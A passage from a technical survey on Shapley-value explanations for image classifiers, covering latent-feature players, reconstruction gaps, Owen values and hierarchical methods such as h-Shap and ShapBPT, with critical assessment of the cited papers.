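1. Encode the explicand $x$ and a random data point $x'$.
2. Take the features in $S$ from $z(x)$ and all the others from $z(x')$.
3. Decode the combined list into an image.
4. Run the classifier on that image.
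5. Repeat with other data points and average the outputs.

As a formula, this is

$$\tilde v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\Bigl[f_y\bigl(\tilde x\bigl(z_S(x),\, z_{\bar S}(x')\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $f_y$ is the model's output for class $y$, $p(x')$ is the distribution of the data, $z_S(x)$ contains the explicand's latent features in $S$, and $z_{\bar S}(x')$ contains the other data point's features outside $S$. This is the marginal value function again, applied to the decoder and the classifier as if they were one model. Its Shapley values satisfy all four axioms, with latent features as the players.

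Suppose every image in a dataset shows one white disc on a black background, and the two latent features are the disc's horizontal and vertical position. Splicing the pixels of two such images at random gives two speckled discs, while splicing their latent codes gives one intact disc, with its horizontal position from one image and its vertical position from the other. The resulting image could easily be in the dataset. If the latent features are independent and the decoder is accurate, every splice of the codes is plausible. The marginal and conditional value functions then coincide in latent space, so there is no need to choose between them.

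De Mijolla and colleagues estimated each value from 10,000 random samples in most of their experiments. For a model that outputs a probability, this keeps the standard error to at most 0.01. That is precise enough when a handful of players share the output, but the error would be much larger than the average share of a pixel. Each sample takes two model calls and two decoder runs.

### Fourier modes and frequency bands

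The simplest representation they try is the discrete Fourier transform, which involves no learning. It writes an image as a sum of wave patterns called modes, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency. The frequencies run from zero (uniform brightness) to one oscillation every two pixels. The transform has an exact inverse, so decoding loses nothing, and the values for the modes add up to the same total as marginal values for the pixels.

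An image with $n$ pixels has $n$ modes, so the change of basis does not by itself reduce the number of players. De Mijolla and colleagues grouped the three colour channels of each mode into one player, and also grouped pairs of modes that carry redundant information. A 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image still has 514 players after this grouping, and computing its attributions with 10,000 samples per player takes about ten million model calls.

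For larger photographs from ImageNet, binning similar frequencies into bands and treating each band as a single player reduced 224 by 224 modes to 25 players and the number of calls to half a million. For CIFAR-10, a value was computed for every mode, and the values were then added up within each band. The two procedures measure different things, because a group's value as a single player can differ from the sum of its members' values.

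The CIFAR-10 experiment compared an ordinary classifier with a robust one, trained to resist small adversarial perturbations of the pixels. On a picture of a horse, the ordinary classifier's attributions included high frequencies, which people barely notice, while the robust classifier's were concentrated at low frequencies. An adversarial perturbation then changed the ordinary classifier's answer from "horse" to "ship", and the attributions traced the mistake to high-frequency modes. A perturbation of the same size, designed for the robust classifier, didn't change its answer.

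The pattern also held in the global values, which average the attributions for the correct label over the dataset. The global values sum to a measure of accuracy, which is the average probability the model gives to the correct label minus what that average would be if images and labels were paired at random. The ImageNet classifiers showed the same difference between robust and ordinary training.

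For a texture classifier, the attributions peaked at high frequencies when the image had a regular pattern, such as that of a woven fabric. The main text calls the classifier a ResNet-50 and the appendix calls it a ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family, so it isn't clear which one produced the results. The classifier picked the right texture out of 47 for 53.5% of test images. A model that recognises textures by their repetition would be expected to produce these peaks, but there is no known correct attribution to check them against.

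Fourier players don't solve the off-manifold problem. A sharp edge in a photograph is a sum of many waves whose crests line up at the edge. If half of these waves come from another photograph, the crests no longer line up, and the spliced image contains ripples and faint outlines that wouldn't appear in a real photograph. Part of the ordinary classifier's high-frequency credit may reflect its response to these artefacts. Frequency scores also discard location, so they may show that fine detail affected the output, but not whether the detail was on the horse or in the grass.

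*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) extends the binned version. The players are frequency bands ordered from most to least robust, and the paper combines their Shapley values into a single robustness score for the model.

### Disentangled autoencoders

An autoencoder can reduce the number of players without binning. In a disentangled representation, each latent feature controls a single factor of variation, such as an object's size or position. De Mijolla and colleagues tested this approach on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes that vary in exactly five ways: shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The model they explained was a hand-written rule that sorts images into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half.

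The attributions matched the rule. Over the whole dataset, vertical position and scale received most of the credit, and the other three factors received little. For one large sprite with no pixels in the top half, vertical position received the most credit for the lowest class, while scale received a negative value because large sprites usually belong to higher classes. A pixel map couldn't have separated the sprite's shape from its scale, since both affect the same pixels.

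The test is reassuring because the right answer is known, but it is about as favourable as a test can be, with five clean factors and a model that depends on two of them.

Their MNIST experiment is a little harder. The model is again a rule, which checks whether a digit encloses a hole, a patch of black pixels cut off from the edge of the image. A pre-trained autoencoder supplied the latent features, including digit value, stroke thickness and writing style. Digit value had the largest global attribution, as expected, since 0s and 8s almost always have a hole and 1s and 7s almost never do. Writing style also mattered because some people close the top of a 4, and stroke thickness mattered because a thick enough stroke fills in the hole.

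The latent features were not cleanly separated. The feature for stroke thickness also changed the size of the hole in the digit, and one for writing style turned 7s into 9s. De Mijolla and colleagues acknowledge this and expect "a small corruption of the explanation", but they don't measure its size. A feature that changes both thickness and hole size gets a single score for both, and more sampling can't split that score.

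### Editing named attributes

Labels let researchers decide in advance what the players mean. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as age, hair colour and eyeglasses. De Mijolla and colleagues trained a classifier to predict its "attractive" label, with 78.7% accuracy on test images. They explained the classifier using STGAN, an image-editing network designed to change chosen attributes of a face and leave the rest unchanged. To make an attribute absent, STGAN gives the face that attribute's value from another photograph, since there is no explicit code to splice. Another player, "unlabelled", covers everything the attributes leave out. When it is absent, the method starts from another person's photograph and edits it to have the required attributes.

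Gender had the largest global Shapley value, followed by attributes such as age, eyeglasses and blond hair. The labels are biased, since women in the dataset are more than twice as likely as men to carry the "attractive" label. For one young man whom the classifier rated unattractive, being male raised the probability of that rating and being young lowered it, effects that a heat map over his face could not have shown.

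As a check, De Mijolla and colleagues explained a second classifier, trained to detect a slightly open mouth, and the attribute of that name received most of the credit. Another check is less convincing. STGAN's changes to the young man's age were hardly visible but had a strong effect on the classifier. The researchers ran the classifier on a series of such edits, saw its output change, and concluded that it uses age. But the same editing network produced those images, so if STGAN leaves an invisible trace that affects the classifier, the series would show that effect too. Photographs of the same people at different ages would be a better test.

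*Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues, 2022) uses the same dataset and label but replaces the random data points with one specific comparison. It starts from a face generated by StyleGAN2 and chooses a direction of change for each of five attributes: youth, heavy makeup, blond hair, baldness and maleness. A small network called a shift predictor takes the face's latent code and a list of requested changes, and returns the code of the edited face. The empty coalition is the original face, the full coalition is the face with all five changes, and a partial coalition requests only some of them. Computing exact Shapley values requires $2^5 = 32$ images and 32 model calls.

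In one example, the combined changes lowered the attractiveness score from 0.73 to 0.12:

| Change to the face | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| More bald | −0.34 |
| Less young | −0.28 |
| Less blond | −0.03 |
| Less makeup | −0.02 |
| More male | +0.07 |

The values sum to −0.60, which matches the drop of 0.61 up to rounding. A reader can see what the values refer to by comparing the two faces. But they depend on the chosen counterfactual, so a different set of changes to the same face would give different values.

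They also assume that each edit changes only the requested attributes. The training loss checks only those attributes, and only a penalty on how far the latent code moves keeps the others from changing. If the faces with less hair also tend to be older, a request for baldness may add wrinkles, and the attribution to baldness then includes the effect of the wrinkles. Lahiri and colleagues leave such spurious links to future work and suggest using a causal graph of the attributes to avoid them.

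*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) also assigns attribute scores to a pair of faces, but these are not Shapley values. Each score is the change in an attribute's predicted value between the original and the counterfactual, so it measures how much the edit altered the attribute rather than how much the attribute affected the classifier. If an edit added glasses, they would score highly even if the classifier ignored them.

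*Latent SHAP* (2022) tries to avoid decoding and needs only a one-way map from inputs to readable features. This would be convenient because it is much easier to train a network to recognise glasses than to add them. The evaluation includes a logistic-regression classifier and principal component analysis, which has an inverse, so that ordinary SHAP could provide the right answer for comparison. This comparison doesn't show how well the method works on photographs, where no such inverse is available.

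### What the decoder loses

For any method that does decode, efficiency applies to the decoded image. The latent values add up to

$$\sum_i \tilde\phi_i = f_y\bigl(\tilde x(z(x))\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f_y\bigl(\tilde x(z(x'))\bigr)\bigr],$$

and the original prediction $f_y(x)$ appears nowhere in this equation. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 for a photograph, 0.7 for its reconstruction and 0.2 on average, for both real and reconstructed images. The attributions should explain a difference of 0.7, but they add up to 0.5. The remaining 0.2 is a reconstruction gap, and it belongs to whatever the autoencoder threw away. If the autoencoder blurs fur and the classifier recognises dogs by their fur, the most important feature isn't among the players at all.

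Goldwasser and Hooker's MNIST example shows how large such gaps can be. They trained a classifier with 97% accuracy and an autoencoder with 64 latent features. For one badly written 6, the classifier gave the correct digit a probability of 0.15 on the original image and 0.27 on the reconstruction. Latent Shapley values for this digit would start from a prediction nearly twice the real one. One image is weak evidence about the typical gap, but measuring the gap takes only one extra model call, so it would make sense to report it with every latent attribution.

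A small gap is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. The classifier could output 0.9 for the original because of its texture and 0.9 for the reconstruction because of its shape. The totals would then agree, but the explanation would be wrong about the original.

Two of the methods above avoid the gap. The Fourier transform has an exact inverse, and Lahiri and colleagues sample their original faces from the generator, so each face has a known code. They would have to search for a code to reproduce a real photograph, which would reintroduce the gap.

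Another remedy is to treat the reconstruction error $x - \tilde x(z(x))$ as one more player. When that player is present, the error is added to the decoded image, so the full coalition restores $x$ exactly and the attributions add up to the right total. But the error contains fine detail tied to particular locations. If the dog in the original image is on the left and the latent features now put it on the right, adding the error puts fur detail on the left, and the resulting image looks very strange.

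Better decoders also help, but ordinary diffusion models are no use here because, as Goldwasser and Hooker note, their latent space usually has as many dimensions as the image. They name two exceptions, latent diffusion models and diffusion autoencoders. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) introduced the second kind, which splits the code into a compact semantic part and a noise part that changes only minor details, such as the pattern of the hair. *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) describes the resulting codes as "almost perfectly decodable". The semantic features could be players, with all the noise as one more player, much like the "unlabelled" player for CelebA.

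Recent work with diffusion models has mostly aimed to find influential edits, which is a different task from dividing an output among them. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses text-to-image edits to find the attributes that most influence a classifier, and *DiffEx* (2025) looks for interpretable directions in a latent space to explain classifiers of cell images. These attributes and directions could be used as the players in a Shapley calculation.

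### Many latent spaces fit the same data

Even a perfect decoder leaves open which latent features to use. Suppose two independent factors $a$ and $b$, both with a standard normal distribution, determine every image, and the model's output is simply $a$. One autoencoder might use $a$ and $b$ as its latent features. Another might use

$$z_1 = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

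These are also independent and standard normal, and they determine the image just as precisely. Here are the Shapley values for three images under each choice:

| Image $(a, b)$ | Players $a$ and $b$ | Players $z_1$ and $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The model gives the same output for all three images. With the rotated features, the credit moves from one player to the other as $b$ changes, although the model ignores $b$. There is no reconstruction gap here, every splice is a realistic image, and the values are exact.

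Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this ambiguity is general. For any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix the variables completely, so that each new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere, yet leave their joint distribution unchanged. The old and new variables therefore generate the same images with the same probabilities, so a method that learns from images alone cannot tell which set is disentangled.

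The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data and networks have structure that may favour the right features. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods with 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

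Their study covers both dSprites and β-TCVAE, the type of autoencoder that de Mijolla and colleagues used for their dSprites benchmark. De Mijolla and colleagues rotated the latent features by hand to line them up with the horizontal and vertical axes, according to an appendix to that benchmark. This is reasonable when the true factors are known. But someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know which way to rotate, and the Shapley values would look equally plausible either way.

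Labels remove much of this freedom, which favors the attribute-editing methods, but they also limit the explanation to attributes someone thought to label.

Dependence between latent features causes a separate problem. Baldness and hair colour are both sensible attributes of a face, but a splice could combine baldness from one person with blond hair from another, which no real face has. The decoder will still produce an image, from a part of latent space where it had no training data, and the classifier's output on that image is as arbitrary as its output on spliced pixels. Many autoencoders are trained to produce independent features to prevent this. Locatello and colleagues found that this generally works for codes sampled from the encoder's distribution, but not for the means of that distribution, which most people use as the code. For most methods, stronger regularization towards independence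 even made the means more dependent. Conditional imputation could be applied to the latent features instead, and should be easier with 16 numbers than with 784 pixels. However, it brings back the dispute over whether features the model doesn't use should get credit.

### Sending the credit back to pixels

Latent features without names are hard to read, so it is tempting to turn their scores into a heat map. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, do this for networks that recognise targets in synthetic aperture radar images. They train StyleGAN2 on the radar images, along with a second network that finds the latent code of a given image, and compute a Shapley value $\phi(U_p)$ for each latent feature $U_p$. Pixel $i$, with brightness $I_i$, then receives

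$$\phi^M_i = K \sum_p \frac{\partial I_i}{\partial U_p}\, \phi(U_p),$$

where $K$ is one over the number of pixel values. A pixel gets a large share of a latent feature's credit if a small change in that feature has a large effect on the pixel.

The latent values have the properties of Shapley values, but the pixel values mostly don't, although Hu and colleagues maintain that the result keeps them. Suppose an image has two pixels and a single latent feature, which brightens the first pixel exactly as fast as it darkens the second. If the feature's Shapley value is 0.6 and the derivatives are 1 and −1, the pixels receive 0.3 and −0.3. These sum to zero instead of 0.6, so efficiency fails.

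The dummy axiom fails as well. If a latent feature moves both a vehicle and its radar shadow, and the classifier uses only the vehicle, the shadow's pixels still get a share of the attribution. Symmetry also fails, because the generator may change two pixels at different rates even if they are interchangeable to the classifier. The map also depends on the units of the latent features. Doubling a feature's scale halves its derivatives and therefore its effect on the map, although neither the generator nor the classifier has changed.

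The paper argues that the Shapley values of the pixels and those of the latent features have the same sum. This is true of the two original games if the reconstruction is perfect, but it doesn't follow that the redistributed values also have that sum.

The final map, Fusion-Shap, is a weighted average of the redistributed values and ordinary pixel-level SHAP values. The weight is tuned so that multiplying the image by the map reduces the classifier's confidence as little as possible. The redistribution preserved linearity because it is a fixed linear operation on the latent values, but tuning the weight to each model's output breaks that property as well.

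Fusion-Shap may still be a reasonable heat map, although its scores are not Shapley values of the pixels. Hu and colleagues measured infidelity, the error in predicting how the output responds to perturbations of the input, and Fusion-Shap scored 0.00007 against 0.0009 for SHAP. They describe this as the best infidelity of all the methods, but their results give a lower figure for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map. Fusion-Shap was also the least sensitive of the seven methods to small changes in the image. Human raters liked Grad-CAM least and rated Fusion-Shap only slightly higher than SHAP, at 5.95 out of 10 against 5.70.

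### Players inside the network

The reconstruction gap arises because the latent features come from a separate network. The explained network has internal representations of its own, and Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, take their concepts from there. They choose a layer, collect its activations in a vector $a$, and insert a virtual layer that splits $a$ into parts and immediately adds them up again:

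$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k U_k^\top a.$$

The columns of the matrices $U_k$ together form an orthogonal basis, so the sum of the parts restores $a$ exactly and the network's output doesn't change. Each part, or subspace, represents one concept. Chormai and colleagues choose the subspaces to capture as much as possible of what contributes to the output, because activations can vary a lot in a direction that doesn't affect it. For a photograph that the network VGG16 classified as "basketball", four subspaces corresponded roughly to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

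The method works with several attribution techniques, including Shapley values, but its Shapley version is an approximation. It computes Shapley values for the activations, or for groups of them, and then divides each activation's value among the concepts in proportion to their contributions to that activation. Suppose an activation of 2 is the sum of 1.5 from one concept and 0.5 from another, and the network outputs 1 if this activation reaches 2 and 0 otherwise. With zero as the baseline, the activation has a Shapley value of 1, and proportional division gives the concepts 3/4 and 1/4. In a game with the two concepts as players, neither concept alone brings the activation to 2, so each gets 1/2. The results differ because the proportional division is done without running the network with one concept removed.

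Concepts could be the players in such a game, since removing a concept only means leaving its term out of the sum. With four concepts, computing the exact Shapley values takes 16 partial runs of the network. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses games of this kind inside networks, with individual neural units as the players. In one of them, which uses a face generator, the value of a coalition is a set of 32 generated faces instead of a single number.

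Sparse autoencoders are another source of internal players. They rewrite an activation vector as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active for any one input. In vision models, researchers have used them to find features for object parts and textures. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) explains that there are more learned features than dimensions in the activation space. This representation therefore increases the number of possible players, and the game is manageable only if it is restricted to the features that are active for the input.

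*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) defines such a game. To value a coalition, it encodes the activation, sets the absent features to zero, decodes the result, and runs the rest of the network. The decoder is approximate, so this has a reconstruction gap like that of an image autoencoder. *MinShap* also replaces the Shapley average with the smallest marginal contribution, to find features that are redundant given all the others. This works if a feature that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. The bird's head from the earlier example violates this condition, because it adds nothing to an empty picture but adds 1 once a wing is present. Its smallest contribution is therefore zero, and the method would classify it as redundant. Zheng and Raskutti expect the condition to hold approximately for sparse features, but their experiments use ordinary tabular data.

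Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, provide some evidence on this point from language models. For each prompt they take the 16 most active features and remove subsets of them by subtraction:

$$\tilde h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i,$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. Everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in $h$, so the full coalition gives back the original activation and there is no reconstruction gap. They run the network on 384 of the 65,536 coalitions and ask how well a sum of individual effects predicts the output. They don't compute Shapley values, but in an exactly additive game each feature's Shapley value is simply its individual effect, and 17 coalitions would be enough to find them all.

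Many of the games were nearly additive. When Mistral-7B had to make a verb agree with its subject, individual effects left about 2% of the variance unexplained. Ma and colleagues then replaced the 16 features with random rotations of them, which span the same space and have the same sum, and the unexplained share rose to 12%. The learned features did better than the rotations in all 18 combinations of model and task. This suggests a way to choose between rotated latent spaces without labels, by preferring the features whose effects are closest to additive. Additive effects don't prove that a feature means anything to a person, though.

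The features still interacted, since adding terms for pairs of them improved the predicted ranking of coalitions in all 18 combinations. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding combinations of 16 feature directions while it answered 1,400 exam questions. Individual effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including pairs reduced this to 39%. Removing only half of each feature's contribution, instead of all of it, made the game more additive in eight of nine settings, possibly because the activations stayed closer to those that the later layers normally receive.

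## Image regions as the players

Unlike latent features, image regions require neither a decoder nor access to the network's internal activations. A program only has to group the pixels into regions, and it can then remove a region by overwriting its pixels with grey or any other fill. The scores are easy to read because a reader can see what each region contains. However, the attributions depend on where the program draws the boundaries.

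### Fixed regions

The simplest regions are the squares of a grid, but their edges cut through whatever is in the picture. Superpixels follow the contents of the picture more closely. SLIC, a common algorithm for making them, clusters pixels by colour and position. Segmentation models are designed to outline whole objects.

In *Explain Any Concept* (2023), Sun, Ma and colleagues use segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM) as players. They estimate the segments' Shapley values by sampling, and train a small surrogate for each image to reduce the computation each sample needs. The surrogate takes a list of zeros and ones marking which segments are visible, converts it into a feature vector, and passes this to the last layer of the explained network. The full network only labels some masked images for training, and the surrogate evaluates the 50,000 samples. Any mismatch between the surrogate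 and the full network adds structural bias. Sun and colleagues also point out that large superpixels tend to give readable but inaccurate explanations, while small ones tend to give accurate explanations that are hard to read, and that the right size is hard to decide.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, save model calls by restricting the coalitions. Their method, CONE-SHAP, cuts each image into superpixels at three scales (15, 50 and 80 segments) and clusters the segments from all images of a class into 20 concepts, such as a jeep's wheels. A segment's neighbours are the segments that touch it or belong to the same concept. The method picks five neighbours at random and averages the segment's contributions over coalitions drawn only from these five, which takes on the order of $2^5 = 32$ model calls per segment.

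They tested this on 20 ImageNet classes. Removing the five top-ranked concepts cut the classifier's accuracy to 4.7%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary sampled Shapley values and 17.9% for ACE, an earlier concept method. The gain over ordinary sampling is small. Their theorem about the approximation error is also hard to use, because it assumes that a segment shares little information with its neighbours, whereas one would expect the condition to apply to the segments the method leaves out.

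Merging pixels into regions also introduces structural bias, even when the calculation is exact. Suppose we merge the two wings of the bird, patches 2 and 3, into one player. The head and the wings are each worth 0 alone and 1 together, so each player gets 1/2. As separate players, the wings got 1/3 in total.

The difference comes from the joint interaction of −1 among the three patches. The wings receive two-thirds of it as separate players but only half as one player. Interactions between two pixels never cause such a difference. If both pixels are in the same region, that region gets the whole interaction, and otherwise each pixel's region gets half. In both cases, the regions get the same totals as their pixels would. A region's value can therefore differ from the sum of its pixels' values only because of interactions among three or more pixels.

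### The Owen value

In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a rule that takes groups into account but still gives each member its own share. The groups join in a random order, and the members of each group join one by one, also in a random order, before the next group starts. The Owen value of a player is its average contribution over all such orderings. When a player joins, every other group is therefore either entirely present or entirely absent.

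For player $i$ in group $G$, with $m$ groups in total, the formula is

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H} \sum_{S \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}} \cdot \frac{1}{|G|\binom{|G|-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup S)\bigr],$$

where $H$ runs over all sets of other groups and $Q_H$ contains the members of the groups in $H$.

Suppose the groups in the bird game are {1, 2} and {3}, so that the head shares a group with one wing. Four of the six orderings keep the groups together:

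| Ordering | Patch 1 adds | Patch 2 adds | Patch 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Owen value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Under the Owen value, patch 3 loses all its credit, although it has the same role in the classifier as patch 2. Its Shapley value of 1/6 came from the ordering 1, 3, 2, which the Owen value excludes because patch 3 comes between patches 1 and 2, which are in the same group. This grouping is plausible, since the head and the nearer wing could easily end up in one region.

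The Owen value keeps efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, but only part of symmetry. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) describes symmetry as holding within groups and across groups. Two interchangeable members of one group get equal shares, and two interchangeable groups get equal totals. Neither rule guarantees patch 3 the same share as its counterpart, patch 2, because they are in different groups and the groups {1, 2} and {3} are not interchangeable.

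### Halving the image

Groups can contain smaller groups, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* notes that the resulting values are sometimes called Winter values. When every group splits into exactly two, the calculation becomes a short recursion, which Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write out in full:

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q, T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2, T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \ni i \text{ and } T_2,\\[4pt] \dfrac{v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if } T \text{ does not split further.}\end{cases}$$

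$T$ is a region that contains pixel $i$, and $Q$ is the part of the image outside $T$ that is already visible. The calculation starts with $T$ as the whole image and $Q$ empty. At every split, it evaluates each half twice, once with the other half hidden and once with it visible, and averages the two results. For patch 3 of the bird, this gives $\tfrac12[v(\{3\}) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{1,2\})] = 0$, as in the table.

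The Partition Explainer, part of the SHAP software, applies this recursion to rectangles. It cuts the image in half across its longer side, cuts each half in the same way, and can continue down to single pixels. Each split takes two model calls, for $v(Q \cup T_1)$ and $v(Q \cup T_2)$, and leaves four smaller problems. The number of calls needed to expand a tree to depth $d$ is therefore $a(d) = 4a(d-1) + 2$ with $a(0) = 0$, which works out to $\tfrac23(4^d - 1)$. (The appendix to *ShapBPT* prints $d - 1$ in the exponent, which would make the first split free.)

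| Depth | Regions | Calls for Owen values | Coalitions for exact Shapley values of the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 170 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 682 | 4.3 billion |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2.9 billion | $2^{65{,}536}$ |

A balanced tree with $n$ pixels at the bottom has depth $d = \log_2 n$, so $4^d = n^2$, which is the quadratic run time that the SHAP documentation gives for the Partition Explainer. This is far less than $2^n$, but even the 256 by 256 pixel image in the last row of the table would take 2.9 billion calls.

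Users set a limit on the number of model calls. When the program reaches it, the pixels in each unfinished region share that region's credit equally. SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes this as suitable for images and text, where crediting a contiguous chunk of the input makes sense, but potentially undesirable for tabular data.

### Discarding empty quadrants

Most of a large image may be irrelevant to the prediction, and Teneggi and colleagues reduce the number of calls by not exploring those parts. Their method, h-Shap, works as follows:

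1. Split the image into four quadrants and compute their exact Shapley values from the 16 coalitions.
2. Discard every quadrant whose value is not above a threshold $\tau$.
3. Treat each remaining quadrant as an image of its own, with everything outside it replaced by the average of the training data, and repeat.
4. Stop when the regions reach a minimum size $s$. The pixels in the surviving regions share the credit equally, and all others get zero.

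Discarding a quadrant is safe if the classifier outputs 1 exactly when at least one important feature is present. This assumption comes from multiple-instance learning, which studies labels attached to whole collections of items. For example, a blood smear counts as infected if it contains at least one infected cell, so if a quadrant has no infected cells, none of the smaller regions inside it do either.

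The exact Shapley values are easy to find in this case. If there are $k$ important features, each gets $1/k$ by symmetry, and the rest get zero by the dummy axiom. With $s = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, h-Shap returns exactly these values in at most $16\,k \log_4 n$ model calls, or 160 calls per important pixel for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. This guarantee carries over to the original pixel game, but only for models that satisfy the assumption.

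Teneggi and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between h-Shap's map and the exact one is at least $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the minimum region size in pixels. This lower bound falls as the minimum size grows, to only 0.1 for regions of 100 pixels, because a region that h-Shap keeps might contain just one important pixel.

They tested h-Shap on three tasks that roughly fit the assumption:

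- Artificial images of 100 by 120 pixels with coloured shapes, where the classifier had to detect whether any shape was a cross. The test used 300 images with one cross and 300 with six.
- Blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, where the target was a trophozoite, one stage of the malaria parasite. The test used 112 images.
- Street scenes of 960 by 1,280 pixels, where the target was a green traffic light. The test used 300 images.

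The h-Shap paper compared the highlighted pixels with the true location of the target using the F1 score, which penalises both missed pixels and false alarms. In all three tasks, h-Shap was more accurate than the other Shapley-based methods, including the Partition Explainer, and ten to a hundred times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster, and it was less accurate. The other methods did worse on images with one cross than on images with six, while h-Shap did equally well on both. These results are good, but all three tasks involve small, separate targets, any one of which is enough for a positive label.

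### Following the colours

Rashid and colleagues keep the Partition Explainer's recursion but replace its rectangles with a binary partition tree, a structure originally developed for image encoding. A rectangular grid may need many cuts before its pieces match an object's outline, and each extra level multiplies the number of calls by four. If the regions already follow the outline, fewer cuts should be enough.

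The program builds the tree from the bottom up. It starts with every pixel as a region of its own and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance

$$\mathrm{dist}(T_i, T_j) = \mathrm{clr}^2 \cdot \mathrm{area} \cdot \sqrt{\mathrm{perimeter}},$$

until only the whole image remains. All three quantities refer to the merged region, and $\mathrm{clr}^2$ is the sum of its squared colour ranges over the colour channels. The colour term favours merging pixels that look alike, the area term keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter term discourages ragged shapes. In a picture of a dark bird against the sky, the sky would tend to merge with itself long before it merges with the bird.

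None of this requires calling the model. In a test on 100 images, dropping the colour term reduced the best overlap between the map and the object by 24%, and dropping the perimeter term reduced it by 4%.

ShapBPT then works down from the top of the tree and uses its model calls where they seem most useful. According to the main text, it always splits the region with the largest total attribution next, but the pseudocode orders regions by their weight in the recursion. That weight depends only on depth, so the pseudocode version would expand the tree level by level without adapting to the image. The difference matters at realistic call limits, because 1,000 calls are enough for only 32 regions if the program expands every branch equally.

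The evaluation covered seven tasks with 100, 500 and 1,000 calls per image:

| Task | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 | 574 |
| ImageNet photographs, ideal linear model | 574 |
| ImageNet photographs, Swin vision transformer | 621 |
| Objects in MS-COCO scenes, Yolo11s | 274 |
| Hair colour and glasses in CelebA faces | 400 |
| Defects in hazelnuts | 280 |
| ImageNet photographs, ViT-Base16 | 593 |

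Rashid and colleagues compared the methods using insertion and deletion curves and two scores for overlap with the object's true outline. Averaged over the tasks, ShapBPT beat the Partition Explainer, and with only 100 calls it surpassed most of the other methods. On ResNet50, however, the Partition Explainer had a slightly better insertion score, and Grad-CAM matched ShapBPT's overlap scores.

The ideal linear model is the cleanest of these tests. Its output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct map is the object's outline. ShapBPT beat the Partition Explainer at every budget, and the Partition Explainer needed far more calls to reach similar scores. But this game is additive, so any tree gives the exact Shapley values once fully expanded. The test measures how quickly each tree finds the object, but it can't detect the kind of bias that deprived patch 3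 of its credit.

The researchers also showed 20 graduate students four images each, with four maps per image, and asked them to rank the maps by how much each helped them understand the prediction. One of the maps came from LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on images with random superpixels removed.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT, 1,000 calls | 51% | 1.79 |
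| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME, 1,000 calls | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer, 1,000 calls | 6% | 3.24 |

The preference for ShapBPT over the Partition Explainer is clear ($p = 0.00008$). The comparisons with Grad-CAM ($p = 0.079$) and LIME ($p = 0.092$) are not significant at the usual 5% level, and Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary. The students said they liked the clear, crisp maps. A tree built from colour boundaries will tend to produce crisp maps whether or not the classifier uses those boundaries, and the students had no way to check whether it did.

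### Asking the model where to merge

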